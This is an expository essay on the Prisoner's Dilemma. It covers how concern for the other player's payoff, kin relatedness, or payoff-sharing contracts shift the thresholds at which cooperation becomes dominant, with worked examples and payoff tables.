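# When Cooperation Becomes the Dominant Strategy: Interdependent Payoffs, Social Preferences and the Limits of the Prisoner's Dilemma

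## The Prisoner's Dilemma and what its payoffs measure

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The game is the standard model of how people who pursue their individual interests can defeat their common interest.

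The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the suspects care much more about their own freedom than about each other, and the dilemma depends on that detail. Two suspects who cared enough about each other could both prefer silence, even with the same offer. Similarly, two close friends may play a game whose cash prizes have exactly the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma without being in one.

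Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, usually get the credit for discovering the game. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row, to see whether people would learn to reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the name's first appearance in print to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa, though many accounts credit Tucker with it.

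### Why defection is dominant

The game has four possible payoffs. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets T, the temptation, and the one who cooperates gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The standard example sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell of the table, Row's payoff comes first.

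| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| **Row defects** | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases. A choice that is best for a player whatever the others do is a dominant strategy, so defection is dominant for Row and, by symmetry, for Column. Row can reach this conclusion without knowing Column's payoffs or whether Column is rational. A promise from Column to cooperate would not change Row's best choice, because Row would earn more by defecting even if Column kept it.

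This reasoning leaves both players worse off because each player's defection lowers the other's payoff by more than it raises the defector's. Starting from mutual cooperation, Row's switch to defection raises Row's payoff by 2 and lowers Column's by 3. Column's switch then raises Column's payoff by 1 and lowers Row's by 4. Both players end with 1 instead of 3.

Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Dominance is a stronger condition because a dominant choice is best whatever the other players do. An equilibrium choice is best given what the others are doing, so a player who is unsure what they will do may not know which choice is best.

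Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S. In the standard example R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two cooperators receive a larger total (6) than a defector and a cooperator do (5). This requirement matters little unless players care about the total as well as their own payoffs.

The donation game, a simpler version of the dilemma, shows the link with altruism clearly. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c; a defector does neither. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets exactly c more by defecting. The standard example is not a donation game, because defecting there gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

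Ordinary exchange has the donation form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k > 1, then the giver loses V and the receiver gains kV. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both are better off if they swap than if they both keep their caps.

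### Three neighbouring games

A player's preferred move depends on whether R or T is higher when the other player cooperates, and whether S or P is higher when the other defects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection has the higher payoff in both cases. Reversing one or both of these rankings produces a different game. In the table below, each letter refers to the same outcome in every game, so T is still the payoff for defecting against a cooperator even when it is no longer the highest of the four.

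| Game | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Example (T, R, P, S) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect (T > R) | defect (P > S) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | both defect |
| Assurance game | cooperate (R > T) | defect (P > S) | 2, 3, 1, 0 | both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | defect (T > R) | cooperate (S > P) | 5, 3, 0, 1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Dominant cooperation | cooperate (R > T) | cooperate (S > P) | 2, 3, 0, 1 | both cooperate |

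In all four examples R exceeds P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. (If P exceeded R while defection was dominant, both players would defect and neither would wish they had both cooperated.) The table omits equilibria in which players randomise.

The assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt, is the easiest of these to mistake for a solved problem, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and both players like it best. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, since a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting. The definition of equilibrium does not decide between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that it often fails to single out the outcome that sensible players would seem bound to choose, and that theorists disagree about what should be added to it. To cooperate in an assurance game, a player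 needs confidence that the other will cooperate. In Chicken, each player wants to be the one who defects, but if both defect, both get the worst payoff. The last game, where cooperation is dominant, is the only one in which a player can cooperate without forming any view of what the other will do.

### Two readings of the numbers

So far the payoffs have been bare numbers. They can stand for two different things.

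On the first reading, the payoffs are material: what a player receives in money, profit or years of freedom. Experimenters control these and can print them on an instruction sheet. On the second reading, the payoffs measure everything the player cares about, including money. This reading is the usual one in game theory. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman describes the preferences behind the numbers as "total subjective comparative evaluations".

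The second reading does not require the players to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants to feed the children of Bogota. An aid agency will give most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Naming her own city is each saint's dominant strategy, but if both do so, both cities get less than if each had named the other's. Neither saint wants anything for herself. They are in a Prisoner's Dilemma because their aims differ. More generosity towards children in general would not get them out of it, but concern for each other's aims might.

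Suppose, then, that two players of the standard example value the other's money exactly as much as their own. For each outcome, add the two sums. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each of them, mutual defection 1 + 1 = 2, and either of the mixed outcomes 5 + 0 = 5. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Cooperation has become dominant, though nobody has altered the prizes. (Equal concern is more than this requires; how much is enough depends on the payoffs.)

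### The objection that nothing has been solved

The economist Ken Binmore has objected to this way of talking for three decades. His objection rests on revealed preference, the doctrine that preferences are a record of what people choose. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) sets out the argument from Binmore's books. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve was going to cooperate, we write a larger number for him under defection than under cooperation. If he would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, we do the same for that case. Because the numbers come from his choices, it makes no sense to wonder afterwards whether Adam, with those numbers, might cooperate. If he does cooperate, someone filled in the table wrongly, and he was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

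On this view, showing that people who love each other cooperate does not solve the dilemma, because they are playing a different game. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the dilemma trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a deep need to deny the obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly criticizes any proposed solution that tacitly changes the payoffs as a change of subject.

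Lehtinen rejects the part of this argument that concerns revealed preference. Players in a game choose only between strategies, so their choices cannot reveal their preferences over all the possible outcomes, which the full set of payoffs requires. If hypothetical choices count as evidence, both players would presumably choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, a choice the game does not offer. Hausman also denies that behaviour can define preferences, because the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma include each player's preference that the other cooperate, and a player cannot choose the other's move.

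These criticisms do not refute the objection's conclusion, however. Lehtinen agrees that players who really are in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, and that if a player cooperates in a supposed one, the payoff table omitted some of their motives. Anyone who takes the payoffs to include everything a player cares about has to accept both points, whether or not they accept revealed preference.

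An outside observer can see prizes, profits or prison terms, but not what players care about. These material payoffs can have the order T > R > P > S whatever the players feel. The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished the given matrix, which the situation supplies, from the effective matrix, on which people act once they have taken account of each other. The economist Jörgen Weibull draws nearly the same line in *Testing game theory* (2000), where "game protocol" means the rules and their material consequences, and "game" means the protocol plus the players' preferences. The claim that cooperation "becomes" dominant therefore means that the material payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the effective game, in which the players' full concerns replace those payoffs, does not.

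Binmore's method allows payoffs to reflect sympathy. As Lehtinen reports, Binmore separates modelling a game, which means settling the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. Sympathy belongs in the first stage. He objects to people who write down one set of payoffs and then bring in sympathy halfway through the analysis. His objection does not apply to someone who starts from the material payoffs, states a rule for turning them into effective ones, and only then looks for dominant strategies.

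Knowing that two players care about each other is not enough to determine which game they are in. If each player in the standard example counts the other's money at half the value of their own, then defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. This game is Chicken, so cooperation is not dominant even though the players care about each other a good deal. Weibull counts 36 possible games for a single bargaining protocol with three outcomes, since each of two players can rank the outcomes in six ways. A protocol with four outcomes, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, allows 24 rankings for each player and so 576 pairs.

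An analyst who is free to choose the effective payoffs after seeing what people did can make them fit any choice. Northcott and Alexandrova, in a critique of the Prisoner's Dilemma as an explanation, object that economists define utility so thinly that almost anything could count as maximising it. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, argues that fitting a utility function to one set of choices is a tautology unless the function can predict behaviour in at least some new situations. He thinks that the attempts had failed this test, which is the right one for any theory of social preferences.

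The result of a single round cannot show why players cooperated. *Prisoner's dilemma*, a page on a University of British Columbia mathematics site, reports a one-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, in which 15 of 28 players (53.6 per cent) cooperated. Binmore also puts the usual figure for first-time players slightly above half. The 15 may have cared how their partners did. In that case, cooperating was not a dominated choice for them, because their true payoffs differed from the ones on the sheet, as *Cooperation without Reputation* observes of altruists in experiments. Or some may have misread the rules. Binmore prefers a third explanation, that people bring to the laboratory a habit that serves them well in everyday life, where they meet the same partners repeatedly. If so, cooperation should fade as they get used to the game. He cites two surveys of public goods experiments,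 in which each member of a group can contribute to something they all share, and reports that about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

### Cooperation through repetition

Binmore's explanation relies on a way of sustaining cooperation that doesn't require players to care about each other. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment. Suppose the game has no fixed last round, and each round is followed by another with probability q. A player can then cooperate until the other defects, and defect in every round after that. In the standard example, a player who faces this strategy and always cooperates earns 3 in each round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − q). A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + q/(1 − q). Always cooperating earns at least as much as always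 defecting when q is at least one half.

Each round of the repeated game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, even in the effective payoffs. The players keep cooperating because defection could end their cooperation, so each must be able to see what the other did and expect to meet again. This cooperation is an equilibrium but never a dominant strategy, because a player who opens by cooperating against a partner who always defects loses a point by doing so. Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium of the same game. Concern for the other player does not always help, since a player who dislikes hurting a partner may make a less convincing threat.

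## How much weight on the other's payoff makes cooperation dominant

When two players meet only once, neither can punish the other later, so their choices depend only on the effective payoffs of that round. In the simplest rule, each player's effective payoff, which they try to maximise, is their own material payoff plus a times the other's. A player with a = 0 is selfish, one with a = 0.5 values the other's payoff half as much as their own, and one with a = 1 values both equally.

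The rule is older than game theory. In a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined two people bargaining over a contract who felt some sympathy with each other's interests. He suggested that each, in a calm moment, would try to maximise his own utility plus the other's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy", which could differ between the two. Edgeworth thought that such sympathy already affected domestic contracts and might one day affect political ones. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) applies the same formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

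### The two thresholds

Under this rule, Row's effective payoffs are as follows.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R + aR | S + aT |
| **Row defects** | T + aS | P + aP |

Suppose that Column cooperates. Row does at least as well by cooperating when R + aR ≥ T + aS. Collecting the terms in a gives a(R − S) ≥ T − R, or

a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Now suppose that Column defects. Row does at least as well by cooperating when S + aT ≥ P + aP, or

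a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Each threshold is a cost divided by a benefit. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up T − R, and the other gains R − S. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up P − S, and the other gains T − P. Cooperation is dominant only if it is the better choice in both cases, so a must reach the higher of the two thresholds. (A player whose weight is exactly at a threshold is indifferent in that case.)

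In the standard example, the threshold against a cooperator is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3, and the threshold against a defector is (1 − 0)/(5 − 1) = 1/4. Players with a weight below 1/4 are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while cooperation is dominant for those with a weight of 2/3 or more. The weight of one half, which turned the game into Chicken, lies between the two thresholds, so a player with that weight cooperates against a defector but still defects against a cooperator.

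Only differences between payoffs appear in these formulas, so adding ten points to every payoff or paying the players in another currency doesn't change either threshold.

### Which game lies between the thresholds

Raising a can turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game, rather than Chicken, before cooperation becomes dominant. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. At a = 0.5, a player facing a cooperator gets 4.5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, while a player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so each player does best by matching the other's choice.

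To see which threshold is higher in general, multiply out the fractions. The threshold against a cooperator is the higher one when (T − R)(T − P) exceeds (P − S)(R − S). The difference between these two products factors into

(T − S) × [(T + S) − (R + P)].

Since T is always larger than S, the sign of (T + S) − (R + P) determines which game is played between the thresholds. It is Chicken if the sign is positive and an assurance game if the sign is negative.

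| Material payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | (T + S) − (R + P) | Game in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | Assurance game |
| 3, 2, 0, −1 (donation game) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | None |

The players' combined payoffs explain the pattern. In the standard example, two defectors earn 2 between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two cooperators earn 6. The first player to cooperate adds 3 to the total and the second adds only 1, so a moderately altruistic player will cooperate if the other defects but defect if the other cooperates. In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, the corresponding totals are 4, 4 and 6. The first cooperator adds nothing and the second adds 2, so a moderately altruistic player will cooperate only if the other does.

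Another way to put the same condition is that T − R is larger than P − S. Researchers often call T − R greed, because it is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S fear, because it is the loss from being the only one to cooperate. Hashidate divides Prisoner's Dilemmas along this line. (The draft of September 2026 has an error in the case where fear is larger: its main proposition there has selfish players cooperating, although at a = 0 the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and defection is dominant.)

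When greed and fear are equal, the two thresholds coincide, so raising the weight on the other's payoff turns the prisoner's dilemma directly into a game where cooperation is dominant. In the donation game, for example, both thresholds equal c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who gives the other's payoff a third of the weight of their own is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and any greater weight makes cooperation strictly dominant. In the exchange of caps, where each player values the other's cap at k times their own, both thresholds equal 1/k.

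*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) sorts Prisoner's Dilemmas into "acute" and "mild" ones. A dilemma is acute if a player who defects on a cooperator gains more than half of what the cooperator loses, which means the threshold against a cooperator is above one half. The standard example is acute, and the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 is mild. But the mild game needs a larger weight before cooperation becomes dominant (1 instead of 2/3), because its threshold against a defector is higher.

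The scale on which payoffs are measured can change the intermediate game. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies the weight to the logarithms of payoffs, so that losing a given amount matters more to someone who has little. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at a weight of (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). After one point is added to every payoff of the standard example, since zero has no logarithm, this comes to about 0.29 instead of 2/3. The threshold falls because an altruist is more reluctant to exploit a partner who would be left with next to nothing. For the same reason, a player is more afraid of being exploited, so the threshold against a defector rises from 1/4 to about 0.63. Between the two thresholds, the game is now an assurance game. A claim that altruism turns some real conflict into Chicken therefore depends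 on an assumption about how the players value gains and losses, as well as on the order of the payoffs.

### What players do in the intermediate games

Between the thresholds a player's best choice depends on what they expect. Let q be the probability that a player assigns to the other's cooperating. Averaging costs and benefits over the two cases, the player should cooperate if

a ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

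The required weight equals the threshold against a cooperator at q = 1 and the threshold against a defector at q = 0. For any belief in between, it lies between those two thresholds, so if a player's weight reaches the higher one, cooperation is optimal whatever the player believes.

In the assurance game above, with a = 0.5, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. A player who can't predict the other's choice might follow the principle of indifference and treat both possibilities as equally likely (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The weight needed at even odds is (T − R + P − S)/(T + R − P − S), which is 3/5 here. Two players with a = 0.5 who reason this way would both defect, even though each likes mutual cooperation best, while two players with a = 0.7 would both cooperate. A more cautious player, who compares only the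 worst outcome of each choice, would defect at any weight below 1.

In Chicken, a player is less willing to cooperate if they expect the other to cooperate. The standard example with a = 0.5 has an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect one time in nine, an outcome that neither wants. They could avoid it if one always cooperated and the other always defected, but the payoffs don't determine which player should take which role.

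### Two complete altruists

At a = 1 both players want the same thing, the largest possible total. Cooperating with a cooperator is then best if 2R ≥ T + S, and cooperating with a defector is best if T + S ≥ 2P. Cooperation is dominant for complete altruists only if

2R ≥ T + S ≥ 2P.

Neither condition follows from T > R > P > S. Some definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma add the left-hand one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports no known definition that adds the right-hand one.

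Let T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. Two cooperators earn 8 between them, two defectors 6, and a cooperator and a defector 5. A complete altruist, who values the other's payoff as much as their own, should cooperate if they expect the other to cooperate, since 8 is more than 5, and defect if they expect the other to defect, since 6 is more than 5. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and two complete altruists can still end up defecting because each expects it of the other. Cooperation becomes dominant in this game at a weight of 1.5, so each player would have to value the other's money above their own.

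The left-hand condition can fail instead. With T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the total is highest, at 8, when exactly one player defects. Complete altruists don't mind which of them gets the 8, but they have to make different choices without talking to each other.

Edgeworth's bargainers don't have this problem because they can make an agreement and keep it. He wrote that as their sympathy grows, the range of settlements they might reach narrows to the one with the greatest total utility. Once they agree on that goal, they can sign a contract that achieves it, whereas players who move separately can agree on the goal and still fail to reach it.

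### One caring player and one selfish player

A player's thresholds do not depend on the other player's weight. If Row has a weight of 0.75 in the standard example and Column is selfish, cooperation is dominant for Row and defection is dominant for Column. Row then receives 0, the worst material payoff in the table, and Column receives 5. Cooperating is still the right choice given Row's preferences, because this outcome is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to Row, while mutual defection would have been worth 1.75.

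If Row knows that Column is selfish, a much smaller weight is enough to make Row cooperate. Row expects Column to defect, so only the threshold against a defector matters, and any weight above 1/4 exceeds it.

In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, concern by only one player does not change the outcome. Suppose Row's weight is 0.5. Row would like to match a cooperator, but Column is selfish and will defect, so Row defects as well, and would still do so at a weight of 0.9. With Row's weight at 0.5, both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which is worth 4.5 instead of 3 to Row and 3 instead of 2 to Column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a "common knowledge" Prisoner's Dilemma, since defection is dominant for only one player and the other defects because they know that.

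Players often don't know each other's weights. Hashidate studies games in which each player knows only their own weight and has beliefs about the other's. Suppose that everyone who might play the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 has a weight between 1/3 and 1, and that everyone knows this. Every weight is then above the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator but below the threshold for cooperating with a defector, so all cooperate if they expect cooperation and all defect if they expect defection. The same people, with the same accurate beliefs about each other's altruism, can settle into either pattern. Hashidate also finds that this kind of cooperation is fragile, because players who doubt their estimate of others' altruism, and err towards pessimism to be safe, may stop cooperating even though the estimate was right.

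Hashidate concludes from such results that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about one another. This is true only of players whose weight is between the two thresholds. A player whose weight is above both will cooperate whatever they believe, and one whose weight is below both will defect.

### Spite and relative standing

When a is negative, a player counts the other's gain as a loss. Since both thresholds are positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, spite can only make defecting more attractive. In the standard example, a weight of −0.5 raises the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 2 to 3.5, and the gain from defecting on a defector from 1 to 3.

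A player can have a negative weight without being malicious, because they want to be ahead. Suppose they maximise their own payoff plus k times their lead, which is their own payoff minus the other player's. Dividing by 1 + k gives the linear model with a = −k/(1 + k). If a point of lead is worth as much as a point of payoff, k is 1 and a is −0.5. As k grows, a approaches −1, where only the difference counts.

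At a = −1 the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, but defection is still dominant. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth zero to each player, because neither outcome puts anyone ahead, so the players have no reason to prefer one to the other. For any weight between −1 and 0, both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the dilemma remains.

Rivalry can also create a Prisoner's Dilemma where the material payoffs contain none. Take the assurance game from the earlier table, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Selfish players who trust each other will cooperate. But if a = −0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 1.5 to each and defecting on a cooperator is worth 2. Mutual defection is worth 0.5, and cooperating with a defector is worth −1. Defection is dominant, and both would be better off if neither defected. The change happens as soon as a falls below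 −1/3. (A player who dislikes being behind and also dislikes being ahead doesn't fit this model, because the sign of their concern changes with who has more. Inequity aversion needs two numbers.)

### Caring about the other's utility

So far each player has cared about the other's material payoff. People who love each other may instead care about each other's happiness, and each one's happiness then depends partly on the other's. This feedback might seem to make them more altruistic than the weight a implies.

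Write x₁ and x₂ for the material payoffs and U₁ and U₂ for the utilities. Then

U₁ = x₁ + aU₂ and U₂ = x₂ + aU₁.

Substituting the right-hand equation into the left-hand one gives U₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + a²U₁, and therefore

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂)/(1 − a²).

For any a between 0 and 1, the feedback multiplies the value of every outcome by the same positive number, so the ranking of the outcomes does not change. At a = 0.5 that number is 4/3, so mutual cooperation in the standard example is worth 6 to each player instead of 4.5, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 6.67 instead of 5. The effective weight on the other's payoff is still a, and both thresholds stay the same. This also holds if the players have different weights, as long as their product is below 1. Each player's effective weight is then their own.

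At a = 1 the equations break down because each player's joy adds an equal amount to the other's, which then adds the same amount back, and the sum never converges. Above 1, the formula's denominator is negative, which implies that players prefer the outcomes they like least and so makes no sense. A model of complete altruism therefore has to assume that players care about each other's payoffs rather than each other's joy.

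The result also holds only for two players. If three people each put a weight of 1/4 on the utility of each of the others, they also care about one another's payoffs indirectly, through the third person's utility, and the effective weight on another's payoff is 1/3.

### Hamilton's rule

The threshold c/b has a well-known counterpart in biology. Hamilton (1963), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, pointed out that a gene that makes an animal help others at a loss to itself can still spread by natural selection if the animals that receive the help are likely to carry the gene too. The chance that they do is close to the coefficient of relationship r, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. If the relative gains k times what the helper loses, the gene spreads when k is greater than 1/r. A full brother must therefore gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a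 half-brother more than four times as much.

In the notation of the donation game, k is b/c, so Hamilton's condition is r > c/b, with relatedness r in place of the weight a. Hamilton noticed the resemblance in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), where he summarised his theory by saying that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness against its own according to their relationship. The word "seem" matters because the rule describes which genes spread and doesn't require any feeling. The same article also covers selfish acts. A gene for taking from a relative spreads only if the taker gains at least a fraction r of what the relative loses. This corresponds to the threshold against a cooperator, where a defector gains T − R and the other player loses R − S.

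Researchers disagree about how much of social behaviour relatedness explains. Birch and Okasha (2015) describe Wilson and Hölldobler's view that ecological conditions matter more than relatedness in the evolution of insect colonies, and a later critique by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson in 2010 that renewed the debate.

For games other than the donation game, biologists have to decide how relatedness enters the payoffs. Taylor and Nowak treat kin selection as one of five mechanisms that each transform the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses a table that replaces S with (S + rT)/(1 + r) and T with (T + rS)/(1 + r). These are the effective payoffs of the linear model divided by 1 + r, so the thresholds are the same. In the standard example, siblings would be playing Chicken.

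The threshold changes if relatedness affects whom a player meets. Suppose that with probability r a player meets someone who behaves as they do, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A rare defector among cooperators then earns rP + (1 − r)T on average, while the cooperators earn R. In the standard example the two are equal at r = 1/2, not 2/3. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows that Hamilton's rule can still cover games of this kind, but only with payoffs that change with how common each strategy is. In the donation game this adjustment is unnecessary, and both methods give a threshold of c/b.

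## Sharing payoffs by contract or ownership, with two players and with many

Players who are relatives or friends may already care about each other's payoffs. Selfish players can create the same incentives by giving each other a claim on part of their earnings, either through a contract or shares in each other's business.

### Reward transfer

Computer scientists Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied a type of contract they call reward transfer. Before the game, the players commit to passing on fixed shares of whatever they earn. Each player can still choose either move and still wants only to end up with as much as possible.

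Let each of two players pass on a share σ and keep 1 − σ. A player then ends up with 1 − σ times their own payoff plus σ times the other's. Dividing by 1 − σ leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the contract has the same effect as a weight of

a = σ/(1 − σ).

In the standard example, cooperation becomes dominant at a = 2/3, which corresponds to σ = 0.4, so each player may keep at most 60 per cent. At that share, the players end up with the following amounts.

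| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Row is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator, and prefers to cooperate against a defector. If the players keep less than 60 per cent, cooperation is strictly better in both cases. The players lose nothing under the contract as long as both cooperate, because each passes on 1.2 points and receives 1.2. A player who defects on a cooperator hands over 2 of the 5 points.

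Willis and colleagues consider games in which every player keeps the same share of their payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. They define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share that players can keep while cooperation is still dominant. The level is 75 per cent in their own Prisoner's Dilemma, which has T = 4 instead of 5. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to make cooperation dominant.

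With n players, the level is at least 1/n if each player who switches to cooperation raises the group's total. At that share everyone receives the average payoff, so everyone wants the total to be as large as possible. Willis and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a social dilemma, but some Prisoner's Dilemmas fail it. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, which needs a weight of 1.5, each player could keep only 40 per cent of their own payoff and would receive 60 per cent of the other's.

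### When cooperation only has to be an equilibrium

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposes a similar measure with a weaker requirement. It adds a fraction f of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest f at which some outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium. Because the total includes the player's own payoff, the player counts that payoff 1 + f times and everyone else's f times, so the weight on others' payoffs relative to the player's own is a = f/(1 + f).

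The level is calculated by comparing a player's gain from leaving the best outcome with the group's loss. In the standard example, a defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so f = 2 and a = 2/3, and the two measures agree.

They differ when fear is greater than greed, as in the game with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. Defecting on a cooperator raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the group's total by 2, so f = 1/2 and a = 1/3. A contract that let each player keep 75 per cent of their own payoff would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the game would only be an assurance game. Cooperation would be dominant only if each player kept just half, which corresponds to a weight of 1.

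Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to have the highest total payoff, but rejected this because it often gives an infinite value, even for easy games. If two players each receive 1 when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B remains an equilibrium however much they care about the total, since neither gains by switching alone.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma for n players extends the donation game. Each cooperator pays c and gives b to every other player. A player who stops cooperating saves c and reduces the total by b(n − 1) − c, so the selfishness level is

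f = c/(b(n − 1) − c).

As a weight, this is a = c/(b(n − 1)), or c/b for two players. The cost of cooperating doesn't depend on what the others do, so cooperation becomes dominant at the same weight.

### Choosing whom to pay

Sharing equally with every other player can mean giving away more than cooperation requires. Take three players in a ring, each of whom can pay 1 to give the next player 3. If each must split what they pass on equally between the other two, they can keep at most 60 per cent of their payoff before cooperating leaves them worse off, because half of what they pass on goes to a player whose choice doesn't affect them. If each passes a share only to the player whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep 75 per cent, as in the two-player game.

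Willis and colleagues call this higher figure the general self-interest level. To find it, they write the shares as a table, with one row for each player showing how that player's earnings are divided. They then look for the table that maximizes the smallest share any player keeps of their own earnings. Each row must add up to one, no share can be negative, and no player may gain by switching from cooperation to defection, whatever the others do. These conditions are all linear in the shares, so linear programming can find the best table.

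The last condition has to hold for every player and every combination of the others' choices, which makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ inequalities. That is 12 for three players and more than a million for seventeen. A 17-player game took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each extra player roughly tripled the time.

Choosing whom to pay also helps when the best outcome requires players to do different things. In one three-player game, the total is highest when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing treats all three alike, so it cannot determine who should defect. If the players agree on the defector beforehand, unequal transfers can make each player's assigned action a dominant strategy, though some players can then keep only 3/11 of their earnings.

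### How the number of players matters

If each of n players passes on a share σ of their payoff, split equally among the others, the weight on each other player's payoff is σ/((n − 1)(1 − σ)). If cooperation requires a weight a, each player can therefore keep a share of at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). The table compares three ways the benefits of cooperation can spread when cooperating always costs 1.

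| Who gains when one player cooperates | Weight needed, 2 players | Weight needed, 10 players | Share kept, 2 players | Share kept, 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the others gains 3 | 1/3 | 1/27 | 75% | 75% |
| The others split a gain of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 75% | 25% |
| One neighbour gains 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 75% | 75% (25% with equal sharing) |

In Apt and Schäfer's game (top row), adding players makes cooperation more valuable, so a smaller weight on each other player is enough. In the middle row, an altruist needs the same weight for any number of players, but the share that people can keep under a contract falls towards zero as players are added. For example, a person can care a third as much about each of nine others as about themselves, but to create the same incentives by contract, they must give away three points for every point they keep.

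Willis and colleagues also placed players on a circle where everyone affects everyone, but the effect halves with each step of distance. With the same cost and benefit, the general self-interest level never falls below 3/7, or about 43 per cent, however many players join. Each player needs to pay only their two immediate neighbours, because players further away get enough reason to cooperate from their own neighbours. The level does fall when one player, whom they call the tycoon, deals with all the others and they deal only with the tycoon. It falls as quickly as in the middle row of the table, because the tycoon has to pay everyone out of one income.

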